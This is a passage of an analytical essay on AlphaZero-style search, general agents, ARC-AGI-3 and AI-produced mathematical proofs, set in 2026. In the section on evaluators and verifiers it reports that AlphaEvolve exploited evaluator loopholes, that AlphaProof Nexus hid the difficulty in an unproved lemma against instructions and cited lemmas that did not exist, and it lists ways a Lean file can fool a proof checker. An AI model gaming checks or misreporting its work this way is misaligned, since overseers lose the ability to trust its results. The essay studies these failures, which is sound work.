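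*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) showed that small transformers, given suitable data, could learn to search a graph from every point in parallel, with each layer extending the region covered. But larger graphs made this method harder to learn, and neither more parameters nor written reasoning solved the problem. Xu and colleagues had success with written reasoning, but their graphs had a much simpler structure and they showed the models exactly which steps to write.

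### Whether hand-written search is indispensable

The Sokoban studies show that a network can learn to look ahead from rewards alone, without a programmer's search procedure to run or imitate. The chess results can't show this, because tree search supplied the training targets for Leela's network. They do show that a network trained on search results can learn more than a table of good moves.

There is much less evidence that networks can learn a general search procedure. The networks can handle new cases of a familiar task, since the targets move from level to level in Sokoban and from graph to graph in Xu and colleagues' tests. But none of these experiments gave a trained network new rules or a new kind of goal, such as getting the boxes as far from the targets as possible. Cruz suggests trying chess with slightly different rules. MCTS could switch to those rules immediately, although its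 networks might guide it badly until they were retrained.

Hand-written search still improves results. Given enough search, the full Leela program finds the moves that its network had computed but did not ultimately choose. On the hardest Sokoban levels, Guez and colleagues' best network solved 80% in less than 48 minutes of computation. A tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94%, but took 10 hours. The comparison doesn't show how many the larger network would have solved with 10 hours of computation or with more training.

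The depth limits in language models apply to what they can compute before producing the next token. A model that writes out its reasoning can use each step as input to the next, so it can search for much longer without hand-written code choosing the branches. Hand-written search is therefore not indispensable, and the strongest reason to use it is that it reliably adds depth and corrects a network's mistakes.

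## Tests of generality: one algorithm for many tasks, or one agent

In headlines about "general" game players, "general" almost always describes the algorithm. The same training procedure can be used for different games, but the trained network doesn't carry over from one game to another. Single agents that could handle many tasks came later, mostly in systems built on language models.

### One procedure, many networks

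Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero three times, once per game, with the same network design, the same hardware and almost the same settings.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Time to overtake an earlier program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |
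| Numbers describing each square or point | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves the network can output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Final 100-game match | 28 wins, 72 draws | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |

(The opponent in the final Go match was AlphaGo Zero after three days of training.)

A network trained for one game can't simply switch to another. AlphaZero's shogi network takes 362 numbers as input for each square, while a Go position is encoded as 17 for each point, so the network couldn't play Go without new input and output layers. The textbook *Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as an experiment in "constructing a general game player", which can confuse readers about whether one trained network plays every game. Silver and colleagues used the word more carefully in their title, where "general" describes the algorithm.

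MuZero extended the procedure to 57 Atari games, again with a new network for each, so 60 games required 60 networks. It beat R2D2, the previous best learning method, on 42 of the 57. Schrittwieser and colleagues changed some settings between the board games and Atari. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and it discounted future rewards only in Atari. They also supplied a small piece of chess knowledge by lengthening the network's input for chess from the last 8 positions to the last 100, so that it could predict draws correctly.

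MuZero did not cover games with hidden information, such as poker. Its search starts from a position that both players can see, whereas a poker player can't see the opponent's cards. The value of a bet also depends on what the opponent infers from it. If a player bets only with strong hands, for example, opponents will learn to fold. *Student of Games* (2021) addressed this by adding game-theoretic reasoning to self-play and guided search. Its algorithm beat the strongest openly available program at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em and the best earlier program at Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a player whose location is mostly hidden. It also played chess and Go well. The paper includes a proof that the algorithm approaches perfect play as computation and network capacity grow. The algorithm was the same for all four games, but it had to be trained separately for each.

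DreamerV3 covers the widest range of tasks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023, published in *Nature* in 2025) introduced it as a learning algorithm that works "out of the box". Its developers used the same hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, for 2D and 3D worlds, for camera images and joint positions, and for button presses and continuous movements. According to *TransDreamerV3* (2025), it succeeded on more than 150 tasks this way. It also collected diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples, though only occasionally.

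It is hard to use the same settings for every task because tasks differ so much in scale. A learning rate that suits rewards of about 1 can make training unstable when rewards reach 10,000. DreamerV3 addresses this partly by compressing large numbers with a function called symlog, which replaces a positive number *x* with log(1 + *x*), so that 1 becomes 0.69 and 10,000 becomes 9.2. People no longer had to tune the algorithm for each task, but they still had to train a new network for each one.

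DreamerV3 also shows that this kind of generality doesn't depend on tree search. Like MuZero, it learns a model of its environment, but it uses the model to generate imagined sequences for training its policy network. The network then picks each action without searching ahead.

### One network, many tasks

DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a network that used the same weights for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato converted everything, including joint movements and button presses, into one stream of tokens and predicted the next token, as a language model does. It was one agent for many tasks, but it learned from recorded data that its developers had collected for those tasks.

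SIMA 2 is a better test because its developers kept some games out of training. Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (*SIMA 2*, 2025) started from a small Gemini model and trained it mainly on recordings of people playing, then with reinforcement learning. The agent sees the screen but not the game's internal data, and it controls a keyboard and mouse. It receives instructions in ordinary language, such as "Gather wood". On games it had trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players.

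The two held-out test games were ASKA, a Viking survival game from 2024, and Minecraft. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in two. People who had never played either game succeeded on their first attempts at roughly 32% of a sample of tasks in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 26 categories, but they show that the tasks are hard for newcomers. Minecraft was also not entirely new to SIMA 2, because Gemini had learned a great deal about the game from the internet.

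Neither language-model training nor game training alone would have been enough for this. Without the game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks across the ten training environments and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. SIMA 1 had the game training but learned language from scratch, and it did little in unfamiliar games. After the combined training, SIMA 2 scored 8% lower on a coding test, 15% lower on a mathematics test and 20% lower on a science test than the Gemini model it started from. The SIMA Team calls these losses minor, but the drop in science seems larger than that.

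Language models without any such specialisation have since become capable game players, and they can attempt tasks that no AlphaZero network could. For example, OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines.

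### Mathematics with and without a specialised system

Mathematics allows the clearest comparison because specialised and general systems have entered the same contest a year apart. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that a Gemini model scored 35 of 42 points at the next contest, enough for gold. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' limit of four and a half hours. The olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs. The software developer Simon Willison noted that an OpenAI model got the same score by solving the same five problems and missing the sixth.

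| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini with Deep Think |
| Score | 28 of 42 (silver) | 35 of 42 (gold) |
| Input | Formal statements written by experts | Official text |
| Checking | Lean, and a geometry engine | Human graders, afterwards |
| Time | Up to three days for a problem | Within the contest limit |

Deep Think explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before it answers, which Luong and Lockhart call parallel thinking. They don't give the number of parallel attempts, the method of combining them or the total computation. The limit of four and a half hours is less strict than it looks, because a thousand attempts can run in the same time as one. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, describes even the public version as a "high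 compute" setting.

The 2025 model was also a specially trained version of Gemini. Google DeepMind gave it extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving and other reasoning data, a curated collection of good solutions, and general hints on approaching olympiad problems. The olympiad confirmed that the answers were correct but did not examine the system that produced them. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Solvers to Research* that results across formal systems aren't interchangeable, because the translation of the problems, the budget and the unit of evaluation all differ, and comparisons with natural-language systems need at least as much care. The two contests also had different problems.

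Even so, much of the specialised machinery was unnecessary for this contest. In 2025 nobody translated the problems into Lean, and no proof checker had to accept each step. The model already handled many other subjects and was specialised only through training data and advice. General models have since proved research-level theorems in Lean inside h1's plain loop, so they have taken over part of AlphaProof's formal work too.

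### What a proper test would require

In a fair test of single-agent generality, the developers would fix the system's weights before anyone revealed the task, and the task would be of a kind they hadn't trained it for. The system would have limited actions, time and computation. Nobody would write anything specific to the task, such as a simulator to practise in, an evaluator, a reward or a special encoding. The system could use a harness if the harness stayed the same for every task.

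Each condition rules out a way to pass the test without being general. If the weights can change, the developers can train a new specialist for each task and call it the same agent. With an unlimited budget, a system can try things at random until something works. The condition on human work is the hardest to enforce, because a well-chosen input format or reward can contain much of the solution.

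The closest existing test is *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of puzzle games from the foundation behind Chollet's earlier benchmarks. The player sees a 64×64 grid in 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to discover both by acting. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are also new to the game, which penalises brute force. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

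The designers tested whether their games were really different by comparing the programs needed to solve them. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. They also kept many of the games secret.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best score on the benchmark's semi-private games as 0.51% in March 2026, when the benchmark appeared, and 7.78% in July, by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then found that Sol did much better if the harness kept its reasoning from one turn to the next and condensed long histories instead of losing them. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had solved any level beyond the first.

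By September, GPT-6 Astra had surpassed the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, which preserves reasoning and condenses history. In a run with that harness, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

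The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from memory. Astra used the same memory method for every game, so it doesn't break the rule against task-specific work. The result is weaker on computation. The best run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, so Astra almost certainly cost more per game than people did.

The table compares the main systems with the proposed conditions.

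| System | Same weights for every task? | New task? | Limited experience of the task? | What people supplied for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | No | No | No, at least 21 million games | Rules, encoding and a training run |
| MuZero | No | No | No, up to 20 billion frames per Atari game | Encoding, reward and a training run |
| Gato, on its 604 tasks | Yes | No | No | Recorded data |
| SIMA 2, on held-out games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Instructions |
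| Deep Think, 2025 olympiad | Yes, as far as is known | New problems of a familiar kind | Yes, but computation undisclosed | Olympiad solutions and hints |
| GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Yes, though similar games may have been in training | Yes, every action counts | A signal at the end of each level |

AlphaZero and MuZero were not designed for this test and fail nearly every part of it. SIMA 2 passes several parts, though its performance is modest. Astra comes closest to passing every part, but only within a narrow class of games.

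### Two inferences from the same record

AlphaZero and its successors give only limited support to the idea that a general algorithm is most of the way to a general agent. On this view, once a procedure can learn any game, the only remaining step is to train one large network on enough of them. Between AlphaZero and DreamerV3, the number of tasks that one procedure could learn rose from 3 to more than 150, but each trained network still handled only one. Broad agents came instead from language models trained on an enormous range of human writing. Reinforcement learning then made those models better at acting and proving, so the general algorithm did matter, but AlphaZero's success gave little indication of how to obtain the breadth those models started with.

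The opposite reading is that the generality came from people, who chose tasks with clear rules, wrote the simulators, defined the rewards and encoded each problem in a form that suited the network. *ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar argument about reasoning models. It says they can automate a field only if the model has enough knowledge of the field and the field provides exact feedback on correctness. Since people have to supply both, the paper concludes that such models remain "bottlenecked by human intelligence".

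This describes AlphaZero well. If people supply the general part separately for each task, a system should fail when it meets a task without instructions, a practice simulator or a stated goal. The leading models did fail at such tasks in March 2026, but six months later Astra did not, so the strong form of the argument is wrong for small puzzle games.

Models now supply some of the missing parts themselves. In a separate harness that let it run code, Astra wrote its own simulators, search algorithms and planners for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Zeng and colleagues designed a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past observations and plan inside it. They report about 99% on the public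 games without changing any weights, although they reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. Models can also supply goals and rewards. In ASKA, one Gemini model set tasks for SIMA 2, another scored videos of its attempts, and training on the scored attempts improved its play. This training changes the weights, so it falls outside the proposed test, but it removes work that people used to do.

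A weaker form of the second argument still holds. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that developers may have beaten the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks partly by generating huge numbers of similar puzzles, checking the answers and training on the successful reasoning. It cites a Gemini model that used ARC-AGI's standard colour codes although the prompt never mentioned them. Developers could have done something similar for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark after March, and outsiders can't rule this out for Astra.

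If it did happen, the human work would have gone into a whole class of games rather than into each game, which matters for forecasts. If a system takes *F* hours of human work once and *m* hours for each new task, *n* tasks take *F* + *nm* hours. AlphaZero needed new rules, a new encoding and a new training run for every game, so its *m* was never close to zero. For Astra on an unseen puzzle game, *m* is close to zero, however large *F* may have been. Nobody has measured how far a task can be from the system's training before *m* rises again.

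Results on ARC-AGI-3 can't settle that question for most real work, because the benchmark's games are deterministic, have fixed goals, and show the player when a level is complete. ARC Prize gives the determinism and fixed goals as reasons for not calling Astra a general intelligence, and is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

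## What the record shows about dependence on simulators and verifiers

A game of Go ends with a winner, Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and an ARC-AGI-3 game signals when a level is complete. Most jobs have no such signal. How far the methods behind AlphaGo, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve can spread therefore depends on how reliable the signal has to be, and on whether strong models can do without it.

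### What a checker's mistakes cost

Generating more candidates helps only if there is a way to tell the good ones from the bad. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance that 500 attempts include a correct answer is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or 99.3%, and a perfect checker would find it. Without a checker, about 5 of the 500 answers would still be right, but picking one at random would succeed only 1% of the time.

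Now suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. From 500 attempts it will accept about 5 correct answers and 4.95 wrong ones, so about half of what it accepts is wrong. Further attempts don't help, because both numbers grow together. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *f* is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

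*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) · *f*)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. On a problem a hundred times harder, with *p* = 0.01%, 50,000 attempts would again include at least one correct answer 99.3% of the time, but only 1% of the accepted answers would be correct. A much less accurate checker is enough when the model is strong. If the model is right 70% of the time and the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, 96% of the accepted answers are correct.

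Rejecting correct answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. A checker that accepted no wrong answers but rejected half of the correct ones would still yield a correct answer from 500 attempts 92% of the time, and more attempts would make up for the rejected answers.

The formula assumes that wrong answers arrive at random, so it underestimates the errors in an evolutionary loop. When a candidate scores high because of a mistake in the evaluator, the loop keeps it and prompts the language model for variations on it. The evaluator's error rate can therefore be far higher on the wrong answers that a search finds than on ordinary ones.

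### Evaluators with loopholes

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, they report that it sometimes found loopholes in their set-up instead of solutions. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator tested a condition only at certain points when it had to hold everywhere. Others arose because the evaluator relied on a cheap language model's answers.

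In a simple example of the first kind, a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, but the evaluator tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10π*x*) passes because it equals zero at all eleven points, though it is negative everywhere in between. A search that scores higher by lowering the function will tend to find something like this. To prevent it, someone has to write an evaluator that proves the condition for the whole interval, which is harder than testing a few points.

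Benchmark designers have had similar trouble with verifiers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) discusses two earlier collections of open problems, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, both limited to problems whose solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph or a polynomial. HorizonMath accepts some formulas if they match a known number to high precision. An entrant could therefore submit the number itself, so the benchmark uses a language model to catch this. FrontierMath: Open Problems has a separate verifier for each problem, and its maintainers removed two problems in July 2026 because the verifiers weren't reliable enough at recognising correct solutions. A verifier of this kind also can't confirm that no such object exists, and the maintainers estimate that 10% to 40% of their problems have no solution in the required form.

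Adamczewski and Bloom's main objection is that most open problems don't fit this format, because they require a proof of a general statement. Lean can check such proofs, but checking an AI system's proofs requires precautions. A Lean file can run programs while it compiles, redefine a term that the theorem depends on, add the desired result as an axiom, or switch off the kernel, the core program that checks each step. Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, guards against all of these. It compiles the file in isolation, requires the theorem and its definitions to be identical to a trusted copy, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

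Tsoukalas and colleagues examined failed attempts by AlphaProof Nexus and found that the agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the goal, even when instructed not to. In other attempts, it relied on lemmas that it described as established results but that did not exist. A tired referee might have missed either flaw, but Lean rejects a proof with a gap in it.

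### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. The word "density" caused two such misformalisations in AlphaProof Nexus's Erdős problems. The natural density of a set is the limit, as *N* grows, of the share of whole numbers up to *N* that belong to it. If the share keeps swinging between 10% and 30%, the set has a lower density of 10% and an upper density of 30%, but no natural density because there is no limit.

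The formal versions of problems 125 and 741(i) first used natural density, and the agent resolved both. People then changed the statements to use lower density for problem 125 and upper density for 741(i), and the agent resolved those too. The answer to problem 125 stayed the same, but Adamczewski and Bloom note that the agent disproved 741(i) for natural density and proved it for upper density, and that the version with lower density remains open.

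They also found that the agent's nine solved statements belong to seven numbered problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. Two others, 12 and 138, are still open because the agent proved only some parts of the first and a variant of the second. Describing the result as "nine Erdős problems" therefore overstates it, although the proofs are no less correct.

h1, the plain loop from Moalla and colleagues, exposed several more misformalisations by finding short disproofs. One was of the Poincaré conjecture, whose formal version lacked a hypothesis. In that case nobody could be misled, since Grigori Perelman had proved the real conjecture two decades earlier. A disproof of an open problem gives no such warning, although a suspiciously short one ought to make people reread the statement.

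Tsoukalas and colleagues used a partial safeguard for the integer sequences. Before trying a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition produced the first few terms of the published sequence. This check catches a wrong definition, but not a wrongly translated conjecture about a correctly defined sequence.

An answer can also solve a problem as published but not as its author intended. Problem 57 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green asks whether two families of functions coincide, and AlphaProof Nexus solved it for real-valued functions. After the proof had passed the machine check, Green explained that he had meant complex-valued functions. The agent couldn't prove that version immediately, but a numerical search suggested a counterexample, and the agent proved that it worked.

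### A perfect verifier with little to accept

FrontierMath Erdős has a nearly perfect verifier. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the catalogue of Erdős problems, picked 68 open conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must produce a proof or disproof that Comparator accepts. When the benchmark appeared in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

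Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Conjecture 1, which Erdős made in 1931, concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, as with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Astra showed that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

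The table shows that repeated attempts, checked by a verifier, produced proofs where Astra had a reasonable chance of success. On the other 56 conjectures, 172 attempts produced no proofs. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 1.7%. Lean correctly rejected every failed proof, but a rejection doesn't identify the idea the model is missing. The whole effort cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

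A model can score low on FrontierMath Erdős even if its mathematics is good, because its proofs must also be written in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model's argument disproving Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, while a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. The paper could cite a deep theorem, but the Lean version had to prove it from scratch because Lean's library lacked it. A model with $300 to spend might find the right argument but run out of money before it finishes writing the proof in Lean.

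Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, with many of the solutions coming from a single release of results by OpenAI. Lean was available throughout, so most of the progress must have come from better models or larger budgets.

### What general models proved in 2026

General models produced several famous mathematical results in 2026, and a formal verifier played a different role in each. The important difference is whether the verifier guides the search, by determining what the system tries next, or only confirms a finished answer.

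The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is the clearest case of finding a proof without formal verification. OpenAI's model wrote it in ordinary language in May, and nine outside mathematicians checked it, according to The Decoder. The Lean version came later, and neither the mathematicians nor Lean guided the search.

An explicit counterexample in three dimensions disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July. Levent Alpöge said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture states that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed. A single map of that kind that sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute it, and a computer can check such a counterexample almost at once. A model could use the same calculation to test candidates as it works, but the ease of checking is not evidence that Claude did so.

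The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Refuting it required an algorithm and a proof of its running time on very large inputs, which tests on small inputs cannot establish. OpenAI's refutation, released in October, came with a Lean proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people could soon confirm the idea without the Lean file. The Lean proof establishes that the answer is right, but it does not show that Lean's feedback helped to find it.

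The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, relied on Lean far more heavily. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had found the proof with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper, only Lean code. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he began with an easier version of the setting, then moved the work to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made an important suggestion near the end. So a mathematician's judgement guided the search for ideas. Writing the formal proof must have depended on feedback from Lean, since nobody could produce 17 million lines of correct code without compiling it along the way.

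The Lean community endorsed this proof within a day, using four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published the week before. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) describes them:

- The statement must be right. Alpöge proved the version already in Mathlib, which experts had examined many times.
- The code must compile in full. This took about 100 GB of memory, and dozens of people reported success.
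- Nothing in the code may quietly change a definition or add an axiom. Comparator and a second tool confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's own.
- A bug in Lean must not be responsible. Lean's kernel had once had a flaw that could have let a false proof through, so people ran the exported proof, a 61.6 GB file, through several independently written kernels. One of them took 28 minutes.

A human referee could not have done this, because a person reading one line per second without stopping would need more than six months to get through 17 million lines.

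OpenAI's release of 6 October is better evidence about ordinary success rates because it includes an approximate number of failures. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model solved 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9%, with 63% of the 372 solved in full and another 27% in special cases. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) adds that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

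Only 42% of the 372 proofs had a complete Lean certificate. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. At a 9% success rate, screening that let through 1% of the failed attempts would have added about 36 wrong results to the list. The three withdrawals suggest OpenAI's screening was better than that, though four days is very little time for mathematicians to read hundreds of papers.

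| Result | Form of the answer | What confirmed it | Did a formal checker guide the search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 18-page proof | Nine mathematicians | No |
| Jacobian conjecture | Counterexample | Direct calculation | Unknown; calculation could have |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Algorithm with Lean proof | Lean, then simpler proofs by people | Unknown |
| OpenAI's 372 problems | Papers, 42% with full Lean proofs | Lean for some | Unknown |
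| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean | Several Lean kernels | In writing the proof; a person guided the ideas |

A smaller experiment measured what models can do without formal proofs. First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, gave AI systems ten unpublished research problems that had known solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the answers, which were in ordinary language. GPT-6 Astra, queried once per problem, solved seven for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness around the same model, solved nine for $1,888. Kimi K3, an open-weight model in its own harness, solved none and cost about $2,000. Extra computation can therefore help without a formal checker, but only if the model is already good at the task, as we would expect from the formula for *p* and *f*.

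A model can therefore find new mathematics without a formal verifier, though someone or something still has to check the result. But a model that uses no verifier when it answers may have learned from one in training. Google DeepMind trained its 2025 olympiad model on theorem-proving data with reinforcement learning, and the other companies have published too little for outsiders to tell how much of their models' ability came from training on checkable tasks.

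Lean also can't verify that a result is new, because a proof copied from an old journal compiles just as well as an original one. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, said that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

### How far checking can spread

Software is the most promising area for formal checking outside mathematics. In November 2026, Google DeepMind used AlphaProof Code to verify part of Signal, the messaging software. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of the task. An agent guided by people specifies in Lean what the program must guarantee. A formal model describes what each processor instruction does. Teams of agents then prove, without human help, that the compiled program meets the specification.

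The guarantees include forward secrecy, meaning an attacker who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, meaning a conversation becomes safe again some time after a break-in. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on 26,000 lines of specification and processor model that people have to trust. People therefore have much less to read, one line for every 250 lines of proof, but a mistake in the trusted lines could make the whole proof worthless.

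The project took four weeks and found no new flaws, according to the account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. The system correctly identified known vulnerabilities in older versions of Signal. This is a useful test because a specification that was too weak would have missed them, but it doesn't rule out kinds of flaws that nobody has thought to specify. The proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that it excludes group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes.

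AI has made formal verification much faster. Slides by Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describe an AI-assisted project on the rules that keep programs in the language Move from misusing memory. It took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. As proofs become easier to produce, the limit on what can be verified becomes how precisely people can specify what they want. They can do this for encryption, because researchers have spent decades defining security, but nobody has a definition of a good school curriculum that a proof checker could use.

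Learned world models might replace missing simulators, but they need experience to learn from. MuZero searched inside a model it had learned from a real game that it could play millions of times. A company deciding whether to enter a new market has no such supply of experience. A learned simulator also has errors, and a long search tends to find them for the same reason that AlphaEvolve finds loopholes.

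Language models can grade work for which nobody can write an evaluator. AlphaProof Nexus uses them safely because they only rank unfinished proofs, and Lean still checks whether a proof is complete. A wrong ranking wastes search time but can't make the system accept a false proof. Developers also use language models to supply rewards in training, for example by scoring an essay or a piece of advice against a list of criteria. Nothing checks those scores, so the model being trained is rewarded for whatever the grader scores highly, including confident mistakes that the grader can't detect.

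Adding a second grader that is a similar model may not help much. If two graders each accept 10% of wrong answers, both will accept only 1% if their errors are independent, but nearly 10% if they mostly make the same errors. Graders trained on similar text probably share many errors, so adding more of them is a poor substitute for an independent check such as an experiment.

### Work that has no checker

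Sceptics argue that most valuable work is more like writing a curriculum than proving a theorem. Even in mathematics, a proof checker can't determine which lemmas are worth stating. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out what the crucial lemmas should say is often much harder than proving them. On this view, the results of 2026 come from the part of intellectual work that is easiest to check, and provide little evidence about the rest.

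Some direct evidence for this comes from Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models that lead its general index of AI capabilities. But this result can't show that the models failed because the tasks lacked a checker. Real tasks also depend on knowing the organisation, its habits and its earlier decisions, and a model could fail because it lacks any of this knowledge.

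The reply is that people also manage without perfect checkers. Editors, hospital boards and senior partners at firms judge work by standards they couldn't write down as a program. They make mistakes, but they get by because most of what competent colleagues give them is already good. The same applies to models. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. If a model is right 1% of the time, more than nine in ten of the answers the grader accepts will be wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, only about one in a hundred will be. As models improve, a greater number of imperfect checks become good enough to use.

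I find it hard to see how that reply could cover tasks where a system gets only one try.

A chess program can explore 500 continuations of a game because it simulates the moves without playing them. A negotiator can't make 500 offers and keep the best, and a surgeon can't undo an operation that went badly. For such tasks, a good checker is not enough, because it can judge an attempt only after any harm is done. Explicit search can help only if a simulator predicts the consequences well. Otherwise, progress depends on making the first attempt more likely to succeed.

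## Safety evidence: explicit search compared with end-to-end learned agents

When a failed attempt can do harm, how a system fails matters as well as how often. Explicit search looks safer at first because programmers chose AlphaZero's goal, wrote its search and can make that search smaller, whereas nobody wrote the goals or methods of an end-to-end learned agent. The table compares the two designs on five properties.

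| Property | Explicit search, as in AlphaZero | End-to-end learned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Did people write the objective? | Yes, but the search mostly maximises a learned estimate of it | They wrote a reward or a prompt; the network may pursue something else |
| Can people inspect the reasoning? | They can see every position and score, but not the reasons for a score | Language models explain themselves in words, sometimes incompletely |
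| Does less computation limit its ability? | Yes, down to the strength of the network alone | Partly, if the agent reasons in writing before it acts |
| How does it handle unfamiliar inputs? | It can fail badly; more search helps | It can fail badly |
| How hard does it exploit a flawed objective? | Harder as the search grows, but only with the moves it has | It learns exploits in training and can use any tool it has |

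Researchers have tested the same network with and without search on unfamiliar inputs and under limits on computation. The evidence on the other properties comes from systems that differ in many ways at once.

### KataGo's defeats

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program, and its training closely follows AlphaZero's. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it. Their adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, not KataGo's. It also used tree search, with KataGo's policy network predicting KataGo's replies. An attacker therefore needs to be able to query a copy of KataGo, but doesn't need to see its weights.

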